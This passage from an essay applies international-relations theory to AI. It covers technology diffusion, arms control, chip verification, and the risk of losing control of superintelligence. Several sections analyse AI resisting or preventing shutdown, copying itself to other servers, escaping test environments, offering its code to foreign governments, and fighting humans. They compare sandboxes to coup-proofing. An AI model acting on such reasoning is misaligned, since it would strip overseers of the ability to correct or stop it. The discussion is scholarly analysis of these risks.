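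The steady growth in METR's time horizons supports the view that AI advances in small steps, but those steps are coming quickly. If they still gave one side a decisive lead, hardened data centres would protect its bid for dominance, and its rivals would have to rely on its promise of restraint.

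## How technology spreads and why leads may shrink

A state that builds the best AI still has to put it to use before its rivals copy it. Some IR scholars think power comes mostly from adopting a technology well, and that its inventor often gains less than a better adopter. They use "diffusion" to mean both the spread of technology between countries, which shrinks the inventor's lead, and its spread within a country, from one industry or branch of the armed forces to the next. A country that spreads a technology internally faster than others can take the lead in it without having invented it.

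### What an innovation costs and disrupts

Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), arguing that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Expensive hardware with no civilian use spreads slowly, so the first state to have it keeps an advantage. Even rich armed forces struggle to adopt an innovation that requires new careers and new ways of fighting, so this kind of innovation is more likely to upset the balance of power.

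The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to narrow AI, or systems built for particular tasks. He described two possible futures. In the first, armed forces use much the same algorithms as businesses, and AI spreads quickly because companies everywhere have commercial reasons to copy it and running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than training it. Leads are then short, and armed forces with similar technology compete through numbers and better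 plans. In the second, early leaders keep their advantage, either because the most important military AI has no civilian counterpart, as with software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, or because computing power costs too much for most countries.

Today's general models partly fit both futures. The same model can write software for a shop or an army, but only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

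Horowitz expected organisations to resist AI that threatened their most prestigious jobs. The US military readily accepted Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone video, because it did not threaten pilots' careers. The military did not fund further work on the X-47B, a drone that could take off and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and the navy instead bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed jets.

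He said little about AGI, but thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead to secure its position before others caught up. He gave no detailed argument for this view, which directly challenges the idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

### Ding's theory of economic power

Jeffrey Ding, who wrote on China's AI strategy as a doctoral student at Oxford, applied the idea of diffusion to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its economy faster than its rivals do. Older "leading-sector" theories hold that it rises by dominating a few new industries. Widespread use of a general-purpose technology raises productivity in almost every industry, while dominance in chemicals or consumer electronics raises it mainly in those industries.

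*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ding's historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because mechanisation spread across many trades. In the late 19th century, Germany made the celebrated breakthroughs in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never gained the economic lead it had been expected to take.

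Ding explains the differences mainly by education. A few brilliant scientists may be enough to make a breakthrough, but thousands of ordinary engineers have to adapt it to mines, banks and farms. British mechanics' institutes trained such people at evening lectures, and American universities later did so with degrees in computer science. Ding therefore concluded that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI. He thinks that American policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students would shrink the supply of AI engineers in the United States.

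Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can be sure that a technology is general-purpose until it has spread. Ding replies that patents give an early indication. If a technology's vocabulary appears in many different classes of patent, the technology probably has many uses.

David Kang, another IR scholar, doubts the Japanese case because Japan had far fewer people than the United States and so could hardly have built the larger economy. Ding answers that Japan came close enough to count as a serious challenger, with 71% of American output at its peak and about 85% of American output per person. But with roughly half the population, Japan would have needed twice the American output per person to match total American output, and faster computerisation alone was unlikely to achieve that. We therefore can't use the case to choose between Ding's explanation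 and Kang's. The choice matters for China, which has four times as many people as the United States and could match total American output with a quarter of the output per person.

### How electricity changed war

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) extended the theory to armed forces. They call the result a "general-purpose military transformation", in which a technology improves many military activities at once, raises industry's capacity to make weapons, and takes decades to have its full effect.

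Their main case is electricity. It produced searchlights, radio and centrally controlled naval guns, rather than the death rays that commentators in the 1890s expected. Even experts failed to foresee some of these uses. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because captains didn't want orders from shore. Radar became important only in the 1940s, some 70 years after the first industrial dynamos.

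Electricity also changed war by powering factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain started the First World War with 154 aircraft and was making 30,000 a year by the end.

Russia's army suffered because the country lacked a strong electrical industry. Russia was good at a few applications of electricity, and jammed Japanese radio in 1904. But its industry relied on imported transformers and measuring instruments, and it had too few trained people. In 1914, one of the two Russian armies at Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders, and they took 100,000 prisoners.

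Russia was poorer than Britain overall, so Ding and Dafoe looked for a technology that didn't depend on a broad industrial base. They chose submarines and found Russia much closer to Britain's level, with 18 modern boats before the war. The check is sensible but imperfect, because submarines also used electric motors, and Russia's submarines suffered when the war cut off the supply of German engines.

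Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz's suggestion that a commercial technology would narrow the gaps between armed forces. An army that buys a dynamo has not electrified, just as a government that downloads an open AI model has not adopted AI. The history of industrialisation supports them. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing in 1790 and China about a third, but by 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%. Slow diffusion can give the best adopter a very large lead, though this takes generations.

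Ding and Dafoe estimated in 2021 that if AI follows the timetable of electricity, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s. They also noted some evidence that new general-purpose technologies now take less time to raise productivity.

### From an idea to a weapon in service

If an AI designed a much better drone swarm, engineers would still have to build and test it, and a government would have to pay for it. Suppliers would need parts, and factories would need new machinery. Officers would then have to decide who commands the swarm and how to fight with it, train the crews, and connect it to existing communications. Dumbacher (2025) argues more generally in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AGI would be an information technology, with no military effect until somebody joins it to hardware or infrastructure.

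James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains why more intelligence might not speed these steps up much. Each involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things that others don't. For example, an air force and a navy may both want to run the swarm, and a contractor may hide its true costs. Fearon cites Arrow's theorem, a result in economics showing that no rule for combining people's preferences can meet a few modest conditions, so an AI can't discover one that does.

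One of those conditions is that no single person dictates the outcome, so the theorem is less of an obstacle to a ruler who can ignore everyone else's preferences. But even a dictator has to find out what subordinates are hiding.

A made-up timetable shows how much the slow steps matter. If a weapon takes two years to design and eight to build and introduce, making design ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 8.2, while making building and introduction twice as fast cuts it to 6. This is why Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains from AGI may go to whichever state uses it to transform its defence industry.

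The delays can also cancel out a lead in AI. If one state gets a new model six months before its rival but takes five years to field weapons based on it, and the rival takes only four, the rival will field them first. They also spread a power shift over a longer period, which, according to the bargaining theory of war, gives the two sides more time to reach a deal.

### Going first in conventional war

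A state that fields a new weapon first may not keep its advantage for long. Weisiger (2025) gives several reasons in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House.

A clever enemy can be unpredictable, like Fearon's general who tosses a coin. If a defender chooses at random which of two roads to block, the attacker gets through only half the time, however intelligent its planner is. Germany famously outwitted its enemies when it conquered France in 1940, but Weisiger points out that the German army could have been cut off if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. AI might find a plan with better odds, but that plan could still fail.

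Horowitz uses the same campaign to show that an army with new ideas can beat an enemy with similar equipment. Both readings are fair, and together they suggest that using a technology better can bring a quick victory but does not guarantee one.

Enemies also adapt. In Ukraine, both armies answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side an advantage becomes a target, and firepower is so heavy that few systems survive for long. An army using AGI would therefore have to keep replacing its equipment, and its factories' output would limit what it could achieve. Fearon adds that better sensors and targeting probably favour the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground.

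These arguments apply mainly to wars between advanced armed forces. Weisiger expects the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't to widen, and Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Weisiger's argument also depends on both sides adapting at roughly the same speed, as they have in Ukraine. If only one side had AI that could design a countermeasure overnight and machines that could build it within a week, the other might never catch up.

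### If AI removes the delays

People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that every earlier technology needed humans to adopt it. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but an AI as capable as a good engineer could do the redesign itself. In their contribution to Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion by quickly replacing workers.

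Ding's theory rests on the claim that countries adopt technology slowly because engineers are scarce. If a company could run a million copies of an AI engineer, computing power, energy, machinery and permission would limit adoption instead. A country would then depend less on its universities and more on its power stations and robot factories.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Fearon, already sees companies' decisions changing the competitive balance within weeks or months. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. METR estimates that Anthropic's research now moves about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, which is further evidence that an organisation can adopt the technology quickly. But adoption is easiest for an AI company, because its staff build the technology themselves and its product is software. A shipyard or an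 army has to change much more of how it works.

Existing factories, with their suppliers and planning rules, must build the first large generation of robots for automated production. The delays could therefore slow the early stages of a takeoff even if they shrink a great deal later.

If the delays in putting a technology to use did shrink, being first would matter more. In the hypothetical timetable, making every step ten times as fast cuts ten years to one. If fielding a weapon took only six months, a state with a six-month lead would have the weapon in service on the day its rival got the model needed to design it. Critics of the diffusion theorists therefore need to show only that the leader will be able to use AI very quickly, even if rivals soon copy it.

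### What the evidence from 2026 supports

The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, roughly as Horowitz would expect in his commercial scenario. China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, a newsletter article on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that China's top model was 2.7% behind the American leader in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. The gap may be larger on difficult work, and the ranking excludes models that companies have not released. In 2025, American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, although Chinese state funds make the two figures hard to compare. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on China, also reports that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025 but still puts the best American models a step ahead.

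Many observers think China has taken the lesson about diffusion more seriously than the United States has. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says China "is running a different kind of race", aimed at widespread use instead of AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to American limits on its chip supply.

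It is unclear whether China is ahead in adopting AI, because the supporting figures are patchy. China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and China Innovation Watch reports that robotics took 38.2% of the country's AI venture capital in 2025. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, Chinese regulators had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services by early 2026, nearly a quarter of them with links to the state. But many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, and a registered service may have few users. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds that surveys of adoption give conflicting results depending on whom they ask and what they count as adoption.

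In an interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding still describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon" that will take decades. The 2026 figures cannot confirm this, because a narrow gap between models is compatible with both slow adoption and a sudden acceleration next year.

A better test would measure the time from a model's release to its routine use in factories, hospitals and armed forces. If that time stayed about the same while models improved greatly, the diffusion theorists would look right. If it fell sharply with each generation, even outside software, history would be a poor guide to AI. The test could also compare firms with few engineers to firms with many. If both adopted AI equally quickly, AI would be supplying the skills that Ding thinks a country has to spend decades teaching.

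## Political theories for a threat that comes from the AI system itself

Theories of racing, preventive war and deterrence treat AI as something states use against one another. But if people lost control of a superintelligence, it could threaten every state, including the one that built it. A few political scientists and philosophers have tried to adapt theories of rivalry between states to this danger, and some of those theories fit it much better than others.

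### Whose security is at stake

Nathan Sears, who finished a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2022, studied human-made threats that could destroy civilisation or cause human extinction. His central idea, as Gunitsky (2026) explains in *We're all going to die?*, was "survival interdependence", meaning that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not states recognise it. Nuclear weapons created this condition, and Sears thought climate catastrophe and AI could do the same.

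National security protects the state, and human security protects individual people. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a third kind of security that would protect humankind over many generations. States would remain key actors alongside global institutions, but they would rely on mutual restraint and resilience.

Sears warned that treating such threats as matters of national security could make them worse. With AI, for example, a government that sees runaway AI as something a rival might build has a reason to build its own AI first, and then two projects could run away instead of one. The government may also keep its safety research secret to preserve its lead, even though sharing it might help prevent an accident in the rival's laboratory that could kill the government's own citizens.

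But a better definition of security doesn't give governments a reason to adopt it. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, since the superpowers kept building weapons long after they knew a war could destroy them both. Sears died in 2023, aged 35, before he could turn his dissertation into a book. Lewis-Jones (2025) has since developed the framework, with nuclear weapons in mind, in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*.

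### What an AI has to lose

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist who served on Sears's doctoral committee, wrote his essay in September 2026, after prominent people in AI had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25%. He objects that such odds can't be calculated without past cases, and there are none, so each figure is only a measure of how confident that person feels. But he thinks even a minuscule chance would deserve attention from IR scholars, few of whom have given it any.

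Gunitsky doubts that nuclear theory will help here, although political scientists have spent eighty years studying the threat of annihilation. He cites John Herz, who wrote in 1957 that air power and nuclear weapons had removed the "hard shell" that once protected a state's territory. Any government that attacked then stood to lose its own population. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, has no cities or industry to lose and no public to answer to.

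People could still threaten to switch an AI system off, but this would deter the system only if it anticipated the punishment and its goals gave it a reason to avoid being shut down. AI agents have already broken out of test environments, and some of them don't seem to have anticipated any punishment. Shutdown may also do little harm to a system that can copy itself, or be copied, to another server.

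Rendall and colleagues expect almost the opposite problem. A superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown, because being switched off would frustrate almost any aim it had. It would therefore have something to lose, but it would also try to remove the switch before anyone could use it. Deterrence therefore works only if the AI cares about being shut down but can't prevent it, and a superintelligence is unlikely to stay in that position for long.

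### Armies and the governments they serve

Gunitsky finds a better comparison in civil-military relations, the study of how governments control their armed forces. A government needs an army strong enough to defeat its enemies, but an army that strong could also overthrow the government. Similarly, the abilities that make an advanced AI useful would also make its defection catastrophic.

Peter Feaver analysed this relationship in *Armed Servants* (2003) as a principal-agent problem. Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and officers choose whether to "work", by doing what civilians want, or "shirk", by following their own preferences. Obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to detect and punish shirking.

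In a much simplified version, suppose an officer gains G from shirking, civilians detect it with probability q, and the officer loses P if punished. The officer obeys if qP is greater than G. If G is 1 and P is 10, any chance of detection above 10% is enough. But if the agent is an AI that loses only 0.5 from being shut down, even certain detection won't make it obey. Gunitsky's objection to deterrence therefore applies to the civil-military comparison too. But unlike deterrence, the comparison also covers monitoring, selection and limits on what the agent can do, all of which might work on an AI that no threat could influence.

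Feaver also argued that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong", so officers should obey even when they know better. This rule would be demanding for a superintelligence, because the system would usually know better.

Autocrats who fear a coup often promote officers for loyalty instead of competence, split up the chain of command and stop units from sharing information. This makes the ruler safer but the army less effective. Gunitsky compares these measures, known as coup-proofing, to AI safety measures such as sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run a system so that it can't affect anything outside. Both work by limiting what the army or the AI system can do. The comparison also helps explain why an AI race is dangerous, because a developer in a close race has good reason to loosen restrictions that slow it down.

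The trade-off differs somewhat for AI. Restrictions nearly always make a system less useful, but aligning it with its users' wishes can make it more useful, since customers want software that does what they ask. On the other hand, a ruler can at least hope that a brilliant general will be loyal, while CNAS (2026) warns that AI misalignment can arise in ordinary training, without any enemy's involvement, and may get worse as systems become more capable.

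The comparison also works less well when there is a foreign enemy. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute the usual view that a stronger army is necessarily a greater danger to its government. Officers planning a coup have to worry about the enemy they would face afterwards, so a serious outside threat can keep them loyal. Michael Desch's *Civilian Control of the Military* supports this with the example of the end of the Cold War, when civilian control worsened in two countries where it had once been close to ideal. The political scientist Harold Lasswell's theory had predicted that it would improve.

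An AI has no homeland to defend, so a threat from China would give an American system no reason to stay loyal. China might even be a useful partner for it. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

An AI that always obeyed its principal would solve Feaver's problem, but it could make everyone else less safe. Torges (2026) points out in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that armies now depend on people who may refuse an order in narrow circumstances. If machines replaced those people, a single hacker, coup plotter or misaligned system might turn much of the force against the country. Dafoe worries about dictators who no longer need soldiers, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* extends that worry to civil servants and other workers, whose jobs an AI loyal only to the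 ruler could also do.

### Dividing power

Republican constitutionalism tries to restrain everyone who holds power, including the legitimate ruler. In a 2024 essay in *Isonomia Quarterly*, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to controlling superintelligence, which they thought would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God".

Deudney set out the tradition's relevance to IR in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argued that people are unsafe under anarchy, where nobody restrains the violent, and also under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. Republics try to avoid both by giving several bodies the power to check one another. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, uses the example of Rome, which the Greek historian Polybius thought was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could each obstruct the others.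 Its stability therefore didn't depend only on the virtue of Romans. Such a system is attractive for AI because nobody can yet verify an AI's motives.

Dividing power works only if the parts don't all fail together. Suppose three AI systems must approve a military strike, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly approve it is only 0.1%. If they are copies of one model, that chance could be close to 10%. The parts also need comparable power. A legislature can restrain a president partly because neither is vastly more intelligent than the other, but a committee of humans would not be so evenly matched with a superintelligence.

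Torges proposes adapting the safeguards that protect nuclear weapons, including codes that prove an order is genuine, limits on how much of the force any one point can control, and a requirement that more than one party approve its use. Commanders have good reason to accept the first two, which protect their own control. They often resist the third, which restrains them, but a republican would care about it most.

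### Whether bargaining would keep the peace

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's theory of war to a conflict between humans and AI. He considers AI systems with their own goals, the ability to reason strategically and roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because a party that can win with almost no losses has no reason to bargain, just as people don't bargain with ants.

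In Fearon's theory, two sides that agree about their chances of winning a war can find a split that both prefer to fighting. But suppose a war would destroy 20% of whatever they are fighting over, and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects to get 56% of the original value by fighting (0.7 × 0.8), so each will demand at least that much, and no split can satisfy both.

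Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war against each other, because there has never been such a war and scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into a chance of victory. Biological weapons, for example, might have no effect on software. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and people who assume that AI will always be docile may put their own chance of winning at 100%.

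Even if both sides agreed about the odds, each improvement in AI would shift power and give humans a motive to attack early. The most important issues to negotiate would probably be whether an AI could improve itself and whether people could switch it off. Any deal on either issue would also shift power, so neither side could safely concede much.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

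States can often reach that level of confidence without negotiating by using what Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are obvious places to stop, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many focal points depend on the two sides being alike. A government may spare enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but AI systems might have no civilians, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

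His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth and giving AI systems property rights so that they can trade with people. He also suggests giving them their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. Trade and territory would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, but also resources they could use in a war.

Bargaining theory therefore doesn't predict that humans and AI will fight, but it identifies conditions that would make war more likely. It also leaves out humans' ability to inspect and retrain their opponent, which no government can do with an enemy's leaders. While that ability lasts, people may not need to bargain. But an AI that expected people to change its goals would have a reason to act first. Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma in which both sides might strike early even if both would prefer to cooperate.

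### Power-seeking by states and machines

Some arguments about AI risk closely resemble neorealism, the school of IR founded by Kenneth Waltz. In his theory, states must look after their own survival because no higher authority will, and those that fail to do so fall behind. John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that a state is safest when it is as powerful as possible, because it can never be sure what others intend.

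The equivalent argument about AI is called instrumental convergence. A system is usually more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it has more resources and nobody shuts it down. Rendall and colleagues add that states will want AI that serves their own interests, and that systems which don't accumulate power will probably lose influence to those that do.

The two theories give different reasons for seeking power. In neorealism, states seek power because they fear one another, so a state alone in the world would have little reason to arm. An AI with an open-ended goal could benefit from more resources even if it had no rivals.

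Neorealists also disagree about how much power is worth seeking. In Waltz's theory, states often do better by being moderate, because seeking too much power provokes other states to balance against them. This reasoning might also apply to an AI that humans could still defeat, but it would not apply to a superintelligence that had nothing to fear from them.

The resemblance is not evidence that AI will seek power. Most ambitious people never try to overthrow a government, because the attempt would probably fail and the punishment would be severe. An AI in a similar position might also find that obedience served its goals best. Rendall and colleagues cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it was hard to justify near-certainty about this danger either way. In a survey that year, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge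 by 2043.

### Loss of control as the third risk of a race

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, while the third is new. Katzke and Futerman also listed three dangers in 2024, but they included damage to liberal democracy instead of defeat by a rival.

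In IR terms, a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy and put itself at the top. The third risk is that the state loses control of its superintelligence. The AI would then be at the top, and the winning state would be as helpless as the losers.

Racing increases this risk by reducing the time and money available for safety research. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, much as some people in the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to communist rule.

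Competitors will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will deploy it.

No state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even hostile governments have a reason to share methods of preventing it. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing may be harder with AI, because a method that makes a system more reliable can also make it more useful to a competitor. Governments also have to believe in the danger, and Rendall and colleagues fear that early success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

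### Whether an AI would have stable aims

One objection to all these comparisons is that an AI may not have stable aims. A state's threats, payments and bargains work only if the opponent's goals last long enough for them to matter. Goldstein assumes that an AI's goals will last, although he gives reasons to expect companies to build goal-directed systems. Gunitsky doubts that sub-agents built for mindless tasks would have any interest in their own survival.

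Training rewards a system's behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour, and people may discover which one a system has only when it faces an unfamiliar situation. A system could also pursue one aim in one task and a conflicting aim in the next. Instrumental convergence would then be a weaker reason to expect a sustained effort to gain power, though the system could still do great harm.

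Governments fall and leaders change their minds, but IR scholars often treat a state as a single actor with stable aims because its territory, population and rivals stay much the same. An AI that its developer retrains every few months, and that runs as thousands of copies with different instructions, has less to keep its aims stable and consistent. Treating an AI as a single actor will become more reasonable if companies build agents that pursue one plan for months.

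Deterrence and bargaining depend most on this assumption. Coup-proofing and the division of power depend on it much less, because they restrict what an agent can do whatever its goals. For example, preventing any single system from commanding more than a tenth of an army's drones helps whether the system is plotting a coup, obeying a hacker or malfunctioning.

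## Arms control and international institutions for AI

A country can protect itself from its own military AI by barring any single system from commanding more than a tenth of its army's drones. The rule protects it from foreign systems only if other governments adopt it too, and no authority above states can force them to comply, a condition IR scholars call anarchy. These scholars have long studied when rivals can still make such agreements.

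### What inspectors need to see

Arms races, like wars, are puzzling because rivals could often agree on the balance of power that the contest would produce, and save the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

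An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the deal. If every inspection thorough enough to deter cheating also reveals too much, no deal is possible.

How thorough it must be depends on how fast a state could arm in secret. In a simplified version of the model, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ in each period, and success is worth G. The cheater loses the benefits of the deal, S, if the programme succeeds or if inspectors detect it first. They detect an unfinished programme with probability τ. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

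λG ≤ [λ + τ(1 − λ)]S.

Suppose G is three times S. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, inspectors need at least a 22% chance of catching it. That minimum rises to 50% if the programme's chance of success is 20%, and to 86% if it is 30%.

The trade-off can ruin a deal, as it did in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States never became confident that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships, which their spies could count without inspectors.

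The model also implies, more hopefully, that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could make a deal however tempting cheating was, even if it might bring a decisive strategic advantage. But the model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, and they surely would when checking something as hard to interpret as AI research.

### The dead zone

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace this to two properties. If a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology has many uses across the economy and the armed forces, a close look reveals many other secrets. Technologies with both properties fall into a category they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms,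 and the table gives an example of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: no agreement |

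A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed largely because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, and the United States no longer demanded inspections. Satellite technology moved in the opposite direction. In 1978 talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The United States refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

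Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons. Of these, only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. They expect AI to join the dead zone. Any sign of a system's military purpose would probably lie deep in its code, and a state that revealed the code might expose other weapons and commercial products that use it.

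The historical record supports this forecast less well than it seems. Five cases are few, and Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity, because states had little reason to limit them. They describe AI as this kind of technology. But states could have far stronger reasons to limit superintelligence than they had to limit electricity, and the data include no comparable case.

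As a fallback, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on how states use AI rather than on what AI they have. They acknowledge that states could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage. That might be tolerable when a drone crosses a border, but not when a superintelligence has escaped human control.

### A cartel of states and companies

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easy to recognise, rather than to limit it. They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's other forces, whereas AI inspectors might learn a great deal. They also doubt that the United States could impose rules alone, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have built competitive models despite American limits on chips.

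The members would first agree on features that only military systems must have, which might include a cryptographic watermark, special chips, separate networks or decisions that humans can follow. They would then audit one another's military systems for these features. They would supply military AI and security guarantees only to countries that accepted the same standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports. That group kept sensitive technology from India until 2008. If the cartel acted early, engineers would build the standards into new weapons, and removing them later would be expensive. Rivals that could recognise each other's military AI would also find it easier to negotiate limits on the most dangerous kinds.

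The leading states would gain because visible weapons deter enemies and because rivals would find it harder to arm in secret. Companies would join for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells for more than other timber, and governments might likewise pay more for certified AI. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also provide services that companies can't, such as the customs checks that support the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for diamonds.

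The weakest part of the plan is the watermark, because a state that wanted to cheat would leave it off and pretend that its system was civilian. To catch cheaters, auditors would have to examine civilian systems as well, which the cartel was supposed to make unnecessary. The cartel would also do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a civilian superintelligence.

Vaynman and Volpe write in a footnote that their proposed cartel would work only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long and the first state to reach AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. The cartel is therefore best suited to a world in which the usual argument about fast takeoff and dominance is wrong.

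### Counting and checking chips

Other researchers begin with hardware because code is easy to copy and hide, while frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors can find and count.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well inspection has worked under agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet arsenals, and nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system in each area has had no known major failure, although undetected violations would not appear in that record. Under weaker systems, inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the rules. Since all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones, Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments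 could extend quickly if they became more worried.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) surveys ways to check compliance with such agreements. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the work, it helps inspectors to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do.

Location is probably the easiest of these to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method is new but far less intrusive than a visit. Governments could test it on chip exports before relying on it for a treaty.

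*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more elaborate procedure for checking what the chips are doing without revealing anyone's secrets. While a data centre works, special hardware produces short codes, called cryptographic commitments, from its data and programs. The codes reveal nothing about the originals, but they would expose any later substitution. The two states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The inspected state later loads its original data there, and the codes prove that the data are genuine. The other state's tests then run on the data, and both sides learn only whether the work broke the rules. The tests can stay secret too, which makes it harder to prepare a model just to pass them.

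The recording hardware could sit in network equipment, so nobody would need to redesign AI chips. Harack and colleagues think this hardware might take only months of focused effort, whereas new chip features would take years to spread. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and treaties have to cover secret military uses. The table gives their conclusions.

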